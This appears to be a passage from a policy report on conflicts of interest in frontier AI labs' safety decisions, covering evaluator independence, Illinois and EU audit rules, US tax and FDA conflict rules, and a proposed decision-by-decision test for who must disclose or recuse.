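Gray Swan runs an online arena in which security specialists try to make models misbehave. Forbes' *This AI Startup’s Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude* reports that its challenges have included OpenAI and Anthropic models before their release. Wing Venture Capital's *Investing in Gray Swan* credits the company's tools with strengthening GPT-5 and Claude before release, though Wing is an investor and so has a reason to praise the company. Gray Swan raised $40 million in May 2026 to expand (Link, 2026, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every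 Major Frontier Lab*).

If Gray Swan helps protect a model and the SSC then reviews those protections, Kolter is judging his own company's work. That is a conflict even if he owns few shares, because a negative judgement would embarrass a company he helped found.

The strength of Kolter's financial interest would depend on his stake in Gray Swan and how much the company earns from OpenAI. Suppose he owned 10 percent of a company worth $200 million, and losing OpenAI as a customer would cut its value by 15 percent. He would lose $3 million if OpenAI's executives chose another supplier, which could make him reluctant to anger them by delaying a model. The executives might be equally reluctant to drop a supplier whose co-founder can halt their releases. But Kolter could also benefit from a reputation for strictness, because Gray Swan earns money when companies worry about security.

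Kolter, a founder of Gray Swan, is a disqualified person because he is a director of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan itself would be one only if he and other insiders together held more than 35 percent of its votes, or if all the facts showed that the company had substantial influence. It would have trouble using the provision for advisers, because his seat on the board means that advice is not its only connection to the Foundation. Even if Gray Swan were a disqualified person, the tax would not address Kolter's position as judge of its work as long as the company charged a fair price.

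Kolter could easily recuse himself from choosing or paying security contractors. Recusing himself from every release that involved Gray Swan might be much more disruptive, because the committee would lose its chair and a specialist in this kind of testing. OpenAI could instead have another company test the protections that the committee reviews. Kolter could also sell any shares he has, as his co-founder, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, did in 2024, but his job and reputation would still tie him to Gray Swan.

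### New rules in Illinois and the EU

Illinois's new law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York have no such requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that a developer can't use an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay for the audit, but it can't make any payment depend on the results.

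Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the auditor examines whether the developer has met the law's requirements for its safety framework. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. An annual audit could therefore reveal that a lab had broken its own rules, but often only after the model's release.

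METR takes no money from labs, but its free use of models might still be a problem under this law. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, describes payment for the audit as the only financial interest allowed. Free computing for METR's other research isn't payment for an audit, so if regulators treated it as a financial interest, METR would have to give it up before auditing the company that provided it.

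The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. It requires companies that sign it to have independent external evaluators test their models, unless a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code or the company can't appoint a qualified evaluator. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the drafters had discussed dropping the requirement but kept it for most cases.

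### Past work, fees and family

The tax test and the Illinois law would treat former insiders differently. Suppose OpenAI's head of research left in 2027, sold all her shares and opened an auditing firm in 2028. If she had been an insider under the tax test, she would remain one until 2032. Under the Illinois rule, as Latham & Watkins describe it, she seems to have no financial interest in OpenAI, so she could audit the work of people she had hired a year earlier.

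Neither approach would do much about people who move from an evaluator to a lab. Balesni was a founding member of the evaluator Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI, and Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before she returned to OpenAI. Nothing suggests that either of them was lenient with OpenAI beforehand. But labs pay far more than nonprofits can, and an evaluator who hopes for a job at a lab has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

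Older connections between organisations are also hard to classify. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. Christiano now sits on the SSC, which may consider METR's findings. The tax test's lookback period wouldn't cover his past connection with METR, but the conflict is weak and disclosing it is probably enough.

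Both rules also do little to account for how much an evaluator depends on the fee. Suppose a small firm earns $5 million a year, $4 million of it from auditing one lab. If that is the usual price for the work, the tax test treats it as a customary fee. The Illinois law would stop the lab from withholding the money after a bad report, but apparently not from hiring another auditor the next year. The small firm would then lose 80 percent of its revenue, while a firm with $400 million in revenue would lose 1 percent if it lost the same contract.

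Grants from other sources can make an evaluator less dependent on a lab. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists a $4.1 million grant in April 2024 from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, and another of $22.7 million in October 2026. A $1 million lab contract would equal about a quarter of the first grant but less than a twentieth of the second. Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers discourage only total dependence on Anthropic and similar companies, so a firm earning 80 percent of its income from them could still qualify.

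The tax test is stricter about family ties. If an evaluation firm's chief executive married an OpenAI Foundation director, she would automatically become a disqualified person. Her firm would become one only if insiders owned enough of it. Marriage isn't itself a financial interest, so the Illinois rule might not apply to the couple unless one of them owned shares that the law attributed to the lab or the auditor. Anthropic's terms, which also cover reviewers' bosses, would exclude her whole firm from reviewing a lab where her husband worked.

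Shared ownership can produce the opposite result. If a lab owned 10 percent of its auditor, the Illinois rule would bar the arrangement, but the 35 percent rule would not make the auditor an insider. The Illinois approach is better for audits because a lab can usually find an auditor it doesn't partly own, and even a small stake gives the public a reason to doubt the report.

### The shortage of qualified evaluators

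A rule that excluded everyone who has worked at a lab, has a friend there or depends on it for access could leave very few people able to do the work. Barnes explains that labs' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models, so METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at a lab. Someone who has never trained a frontier model may not know which records to ask for. A completely independent evaluator who misses a serious fault could do more harm than an expert with a minor conflict of interest, because the lab could cite the favourable report as a reason to go ahead.

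This is a good argument for tolerating past employment and ordinary friendships if the evaluator discloses them. It is much weaker for shares in the lab, because a qualified person can sell them without losing expertise. It also doesn't justify letting the lab approve the evaluator's conclusions. More experts might accept the work if they knew they could publish what they found.

The labs also affect the shortage, because they hire many of the qualified people and decide how much access to offer everyone else. Under the EU code's exception, a company could offer terms that no serious evaluator would accept, such as three days with a model and no right to publish, and then report that it had found nobody suitable. The *Position Statement* from interface, a European policy organisation, proposed allowing the exception only after a four-week search and recommended that the EU's AI Office accredit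 evaluators. A public list of accredited evaluators would make it easier to check whether a lab had contacted them and what terms it had offered.

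## Rewriting the test for safety decisions

The section 4958 test is based on influence over a whole organisation, so it can include a founder's daughter who has nothing to do with AI and leave out an engineer who could have stopped a dangerous test. A lab could still judge people by what they can do, but for one safety decision at a time. The adapted test described here is an illustration, and no law requires a lab to use it.

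Other writers have already proposed parts of the adapted test. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) calls for every consequential decision at a lab to have a named owner, including early decisions such as which incidents to class as minor. Someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision would challenge it beforehand, and the public could read a summary of the record. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes amending state corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board committee of three independent safety experts. The condition on the challenger's pay and promotion is a conflict-of-interest rule for one participant, and the adapted test extends the same check to everyone who can affect the decision.

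### Two existing rules that look past titles

The US Public Health Service's conflict-of-interest rules apply to "investigators" at the universities, companies and other institutions whose research it funds. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2018) defines an investigator as the project's director or anyone else responsible for designing, conducting or reporting the research, "regardless of title or position". Investigators must tell their institution about significant financial interests related to their work, including those of a spouse or dependent child. An interest is significant if shares in a listed company and the past year's payments from it together exceed $5,000, or if it includes any shares in a private company. The institution then decides whether the interest could directly and significantly affect the research.

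This rule is closer to what a lab needs than the tax test, because it connects a person's financial interest to a particular piece of work. But it exempts investigators' shares in their own employer if the employer is a for-profit company. An engineer with $3 million of her lab's shares would not have to report them, while a colleague with $6,000 of shares in a listed chip supplier might have to report those. A lab that copied the rule would have to remove that exemption.

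The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of Institutions regarding Investigator financial conflicts of interest* requires investigators to update their disclosures every year, and within 30 days of acquiring a new interest, even by marriage or inheritance. Under the same rule, a lab's head of testing would have 30 days to disclose that she had married a man with $2 million of the lab's shares. The institution must also take reasonable steps to ensure that subcontractors' investigators follow the rules. At a lab, this could cover outside evaluators.

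Universities have had to decide who belongs on the list. The University of Pittsburgh's *Investigator* includes people who "can materially influence" the research. The University of Oklahoma Health Sciences Center's *Key Definitions* has the lead researcher identify the other investigators, who can include administrative staff. The lead researcher knows who does the work but might prefer to leave out a valued colleague whose investments could create a conflict of interest. At an AI lab, someone outside the project should check the list.

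In UK company law, someone outside the board is a shadow director if the directors are "accustomed to act" on that person's directions or instructions (Companies Act 2006, section 251, *Shadow director*). Since 2015, directors' general duties have applied to shadow directors too, according to ICAEW's *Shadow directors must face up to risks*. The definition might fit someone like Fumo, the state senator whose employees ran his charity, if the charity's directors usually did what he told them.

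But it is narrower than the tax test. Witney writes that it is "actually quite hard" to become a shadow director, because it isn't enough for the directors to seek someone's advice. Microsoft helped to reverse the OpenAI board's decision in November 2023, but one reversal hardly shows that the directors were accustomed to following its instructions. A revenue deadline in a supplier's contract isn't an instruction, though the UK competition authority can consider that kind of dependence in its test of material influence. The rule would also add little at a lab such as Google DeepMind, which is part of a larger group. For the purposes of directors' general duties, a parent company isn't a shadow director merely because its subsidiary's directors follow its instructions.

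A lab can usefully borrow the test's attention to habit. If a release panel has followed the same vice president's wishes in 19 of its last 20 decisions, the lab should treat her as a decision-maker even if she has no seat on the panel. The panel may follow her because she has good judgement, but her financial interests still matter as much as the members' do.

### Building the test

The lab would start by listing its safety decisions, such as approving a training run, choosing and staffing the tests, using a model internally, responding to an alert, releasing or withdrawing a model, and changing the safety rules. Internal use probably needs the most work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that outsiders know far less about how labs decide on internal deployment than about public releases, and that some researchers suspect labs largely lack governance for it. The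 list should also include what happens if nobody acts. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation continued because the staff on call saw no need to stop it.

For each decision, the lab would write down who can start, stop or delay it, and who sets its scope, staff or budget. Official documents identify only some of these people. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), makes the chief executive or a chosen deputy responsible for all final deployment decisions and for resourcing the framework. A lab that relied on such a document would list only one person, but it could find the others by checking who chose the tests for the last five models, who assigned the computing power and whose credentials could halt a run. The lab would need to date each entry, because the engineer on call may change every week.

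Next, the lab would estimate what each person stands to gain or lose from each possible outcome. The estimate should include the interests of the person's household and employer, shares in rival labs, and any job the person hopes to get. It can be rough, since the lab mainly needs to know whether someone has $1,000 at stake or $100 million.

The lab can then choose a response. Disclosure may be enough for a small interest. Recusal suits a conflict that few colleagues share, if someone else can do the work. If nearly everyone inside the lab has the same conflict, people outside it need to approve the decision. A conflicted person can still keep some powers. For example, a chief executive with a large shareholding has a financial reason to release a model too early but little reason to delay it without good cause, so she can keep the power to delay a release.

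### Independent approval and the missing market price

Independent approval could follow the three-step procedure that might have protected a Helion deal from the section 4958 tax. People without a conflict approve the deal in advance, use comparison data to judge the price, and promptly record their decision. Under regulation 53.4958-6 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), these steps create a presumption that the price is fair, which the IRS can overturn only with enough evidence to outweigh the comparison data.

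Under the regulation, approvers can't be insiders who take part in the deal or benefit from it, or relatives of those insiders. They can't work under such an insider's direction, receive pay that the insider approves, or have a material financial interest in the deal. They also can't approve an insider's deal in exchange for the insider approving one of theirs. A board member with a conflict may answer the others' questions but must leave before they debate and vote. The law professor Darryll Jones applied these rules to OpenAI's planned restructuring in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* (2024) and concluded that any director who was going to own shares in the new company should take part only as a buyer.

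For a model release, the same conditions would exclude almost everyone who works at the lab. Senior staff answer to the chief executive, who may also approve their pay, and most of them own shares. That would leave outside directors or trustees with no stake in the lab's value, or independent experts authorised by the board to decide.

The comparison data are a bigger problem. In one of the Treasury's examples, a university wants to pay its president $600,000 (the dollar amounts here are round stand-ins for the example's units), based on a national survey in which presidents earn $100,000 to $700,000. That survey isn't good enough, because it doesn't separate universities by size or location. A better survey shows that presidents of similar universities in the area earn $200,000 to $300,000, and the board can rely on it to pay $275,000.

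Nobody can run such a survey for a dangerous model. Thousands of institutions pay a chief executive, but only a few labs build frontier models, and each new model may have abilities that no earlier one had. A rival's release of a similar model shows only that the rival accepted the risk, perhaps because of its own conflicts of interest. If every lab treated the others' releases as the standard, one reckless release could lower the standard for all of them. A year without a disaster after a release does not prove that the decision was sound either, because a model with a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster will usually not cause one.

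In place of prices, a lab could use risk limits it set before testing, results from outside evaluators and its record of earlier decisions. These are weaker evidence than a price, because a result can depend heavily on the evaluator's method, as METR's did for GPT-5.6 Sol. So following the procedure should not create a presumption that a release is safe. It would show only that people without an obvious reason to favour the release had examined the evidence.

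The regulation's rules for records would carry over more easily. The charity must record who was present for the debate, who voted, what data they used and what any member with a conflict of interest did. The record is due by the next meeting or 60 days after the final action, whichever is later. That is too slow for a model that could do harm on its first day, so a lab should follow Rosenbacke and colleagues and complete the record before anyone acts on the decision. In an emergency stop, the record can wait until the danger is over.

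### An invented release decision

Suppose a lab worth $200 billion plans to release a model next week. Testers find that the model sometimes helps users break into hospitals' computers, and fixing this would take three months. The lab expects the delay to reduce its value by 5 percent.

| Participant | Power over the release | Interest in the outcome | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Makes the final decision under the current rules | Owns 2 percent of the lab; a delay costs her $200 million | May delay alone; needs independent approval to release |
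| Head of testing | Chooses the tests and writes the report | Owns $2 million of shares; a delay costs him $100,000 | Discloses the shares; an outsider checks the report |
| Outside director | Has one of four votes on the safety committee | Owns $3 million of a rival's shares; gains $60,000 if a delay lifts them 2 percent | Recusal |
| Cloud supplier | Can postpone a $2 billion investment if revenue misses a target | Owns 10 percent of the lab; a delay costs it $1 billion | The contract extends the revenue deadline by three months |
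| Outside evaluator | Decides how to count ambiguous test results | Her firm earns 60 percent of its revenue from the lab | Discloses this; commits to a method before seeing the results |

If the lab were a charity, the tax test would automatically cover the chief executive and the director. It might also cover the supplier, depending on the facts. It would probably leave out the head of testing and the evaluator, although the committee relies on them to learn how dangerous the model is.

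The head of testing doesn't recuse himself, because he knows the model better than anyone who could replace him. His shares give him a reason to favour the release, so a recommendation to wait is more credible coming from him, and a reassuring report needs a closer check.

The director who owns shares in the rival leaves, and the three remaining committee members question the chief executive and then ask her to leave too. Two vote to wait and one votes to release. The model stays unreleased, and the record includes their reasons and what the absent director did. If the chief executive had wanted to wait, she could have delayed the release without a vote. But the same model might help hospitals find and repair their own weaknesses, so delay can also do harm. The committee should review any delay that lasts much longer than planned.

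The 5 percent figure is a guess, but whether the lab's value falls by 1 percent or 10, the chief executive loses 2,000 times as much as the head of testing. The committee can't use the test to find out whether the testers overlooked a more serious fault.

### Evidence on recusal and disclosure

The best evidence on how conflicts of interest affect votes comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether to approve a drug, though the agency makes the final decision. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared members with and without reported financial ties, using 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 through 2011.

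Members with a financial interest only in the company seeking approval were more likely to vote for it (odds ratio 1.49). If a member with no conflicts had a 60 percent chance of voting for the company, a member with such an interest would have about a 69 percent chance. If ties made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 3 times in 100. For members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds ratio was 4.97, which would make the chance about 88 percent. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no detectable bias.

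These are associations, and a scientist who already admires a company's drugs may be more willing to advise it. The study also covers only people whom the FDA allowed to vote, so it doesn't measure how much bias recusal prevented. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) reports that earlier research, including a 2009 study that the FDA commissioned, had found no significant link. Pham-Kanter attributed the difference to her much larger data set.

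A later review appears to weaken the case for recusing committee members. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, examined 18 studies published from 2006 to 2022 and found mixed evidence that members' conflicts affected their votes. The link was much stronger for members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Speakers with financial conflicts were more likely to support the product, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. Companies may choose to pay the travel costs of people who already like their drugs, so the money may not have changed anyone's mind. Either way, the committee heard a more favourable selection of testimony. A lab that checked only its voting directors for conflicts would overlook the people who inform them.

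The finding about ties to competitors suggests that an evaluator with several labs as clients may be less inclined to favour any one of them. That wouldn't help when all the labs want the same decision, such as making a safety test less demanding for everyone.

Disclosure is the easiest response to a conflict of interest, but it can make advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people generally don't discount biased advice enough, even when they know about the adviser's conflict. Disclosure can also lead advisers to exaggerate more, possibly because they feel they have given fair warning or because they expect the listener to discount what they say. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, tested both explanations and again found that disclosure could backfire.

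Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* added concern for reputation to an experiment in which advisers informed clients about the value of jars of coins. It concluded that mandatory disclosure can worsen the problem, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. A lab's head of testing has no such competition, because the directors can't easily get a second opinion on an unreleased model.

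*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) acknowledges that some experiments have found benefits from disclosure, but argues that these experiments often made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. Cain also worked on the original research, so this assessment isn't independent. A reasonable precaution is to send disclosures to an official who can order a recusal or a second review. If the head of testing only tells the directors about his shares, they have to guess how much to discount his report.

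### Vagueness, evasion and lost expertise

People would still argue about who belongs on the list, as they do about what counts as a "substantial portion" of a charity. But it is easier to determine whether someone can influence one particular decision. For example, a lab can check whether an engineer's credentials allow her to stop a test. Informal influence is harder to judge, so a compliance officer could rule on unclear cases in advance and include people when in doubt. Those included would often only have to fill in a form. If 300 people each spent two hours a year on it, the total would be 600 hours, which is little for a company with thousands of employees.

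Evasion is a more serious problem. Executives could describe a cut in testing staff as a budget matter and keep it off the list of safety decisions. They could name a junior employee as the owner of a decision they had already made themselves, or recuse themselves and then call a colleague to influence the outcome. Records of who assigned staff and computing would reveal some of this. Employees would have to report the rest, and they may not if they fear being fired. The test therefore depends on whistleblower protection and on the board's willingness to reopen a decision when someone has concealed an interest.

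A test that identifies people will also work less well as labs delegate more to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes labs delegating research to internal AI agents until no human directs, carries out, reviews or authorises it. It cites OpenAI's report that its research organisation uses 5.7 agent workdays per human researcher each day. If an agent chooses which tests to run, the lab could list the person who assigned it that task. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a named owner for agents' standing instructions. But if the listed person never reviews the agent's choices, her financial interests won't help explain why it skipped a test.

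Strict rules could also exclude the people who understand the models best. The FDA's experience suggests that this loss can be small. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 17 meetings about opioids and other painkillers. The FDA issued 496 invitations to members, and there were 15 recusals, about 3 percent. It allowed seven members to take part despite the appearance of a conflict, and gave one a waiver for a financial conflict. That member owned $25,000 to $50,000 of shares in two competing companies, less than 5 percent of the member's investments outside real estate.

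Other fields needed more exceptions. The FDA's cancer drug committee received 24 financial waivers from June 2018 through September 2024. Frontier AI would probably need even more, because so many of its specialists work for a few companies. A lab could follow the FDA's rule and publish the size of the member's interest and the reasons for a waiver at least 15 days before the meeting. It should also publish its criteria for granting waivers, which the FDA still had not done more than 13 years after Congress required it. A recused expert can still answer questions, as the tax regulation allows.

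### When everyone owns shares

A rule that recused every shareholder would leave a lab with almost nobody to test a model. The research rule avoids this by excluding shares in a for-profit employer, but that also excludes the conflict most likely to affect a release. A lab could instead consider how much an interest matters to the person who holds it. The FDA member's shares were a small part of a larger portfolio, whereas a lab engineer may have 80 percent of her savings in one company.

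Staff could keep their shares and their jobs if people without shares had to approve the most serious releases. The lab could also change the pay for a few posts. If the $200 billion lab gave its 200 most influential safety employees cash instead of shares worth an average of $2 million each, it would spend $400 million, or 0.2 percent of its value, and keep the shares. Some of these employees would leave for a company that offered them a chance to become rich. Those who stayed would no longer lose money for each month a release was delayed, but they would also lose one financial reason to be careful, since a disaster could make shares worthless.

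### Who could require a list

A lab's board could adopt the test without a new law. It could order the staff to compile the list of insiders, choose the approvers and pay for outside reviewers. But boards often include people with large interests in the outcome, and a board can quietly drop a policy it never published. The Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI could ask for the list, as could the directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic.

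State attorneys general have power over labs that a nonprofit controls. A list of the people who make safety decisions at OpenAI, and what they own, would help the attorneys general of California and Delaware check whether its directors are meeting their duty to consider only the mission. They have less power to demand such a list from Anthropic, which isn't a charity.

Legislators could cover every large lab. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the attorney general enforces it (California Legislature, 2025). *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as in force at the start of 2026, requires these developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer reviews risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.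 It must also cover the "internal governance practices" that ensure the developer carries out these processes.

The section doesn't require a developer to name the people who make these decisions or disclose their conflicts. A developer could comply by writing that a senior committee reviews each release, even if every member owned $50 million of the developer's shares. The developer must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it doesn't have to say who paid them.

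An amendment could require a lab's framework to list the roles that can start, stop, delay, scope, staff or fund each safety decision, and to explain how the lab handles conflicts of interest. The lab could leave names and personal finances out of the public version and give them to a state official in confidence. The FDA similarly keeps advisory committee members' disclosure forms confidential but makes waivers public. Publishing roles would not reveal how a model works, though a lab might reasonably keep some security staff's duties secret.

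Such an amendment might be hard to pass. Legislators narrowed SB 53 before they approved it, dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. They also removed the attorney general's power to change, by regulation, which developers the law covers.

Congress could also override state laws, as OpenAI has proposed in a federal framework for frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that the proposal describes the override in far more detail than the methods for measuring risk or the institutions that would assess it. If Congress passed the proposal in that form, California might lose the power to require a list of decision-makers before any federal agency was ready to ask for one.
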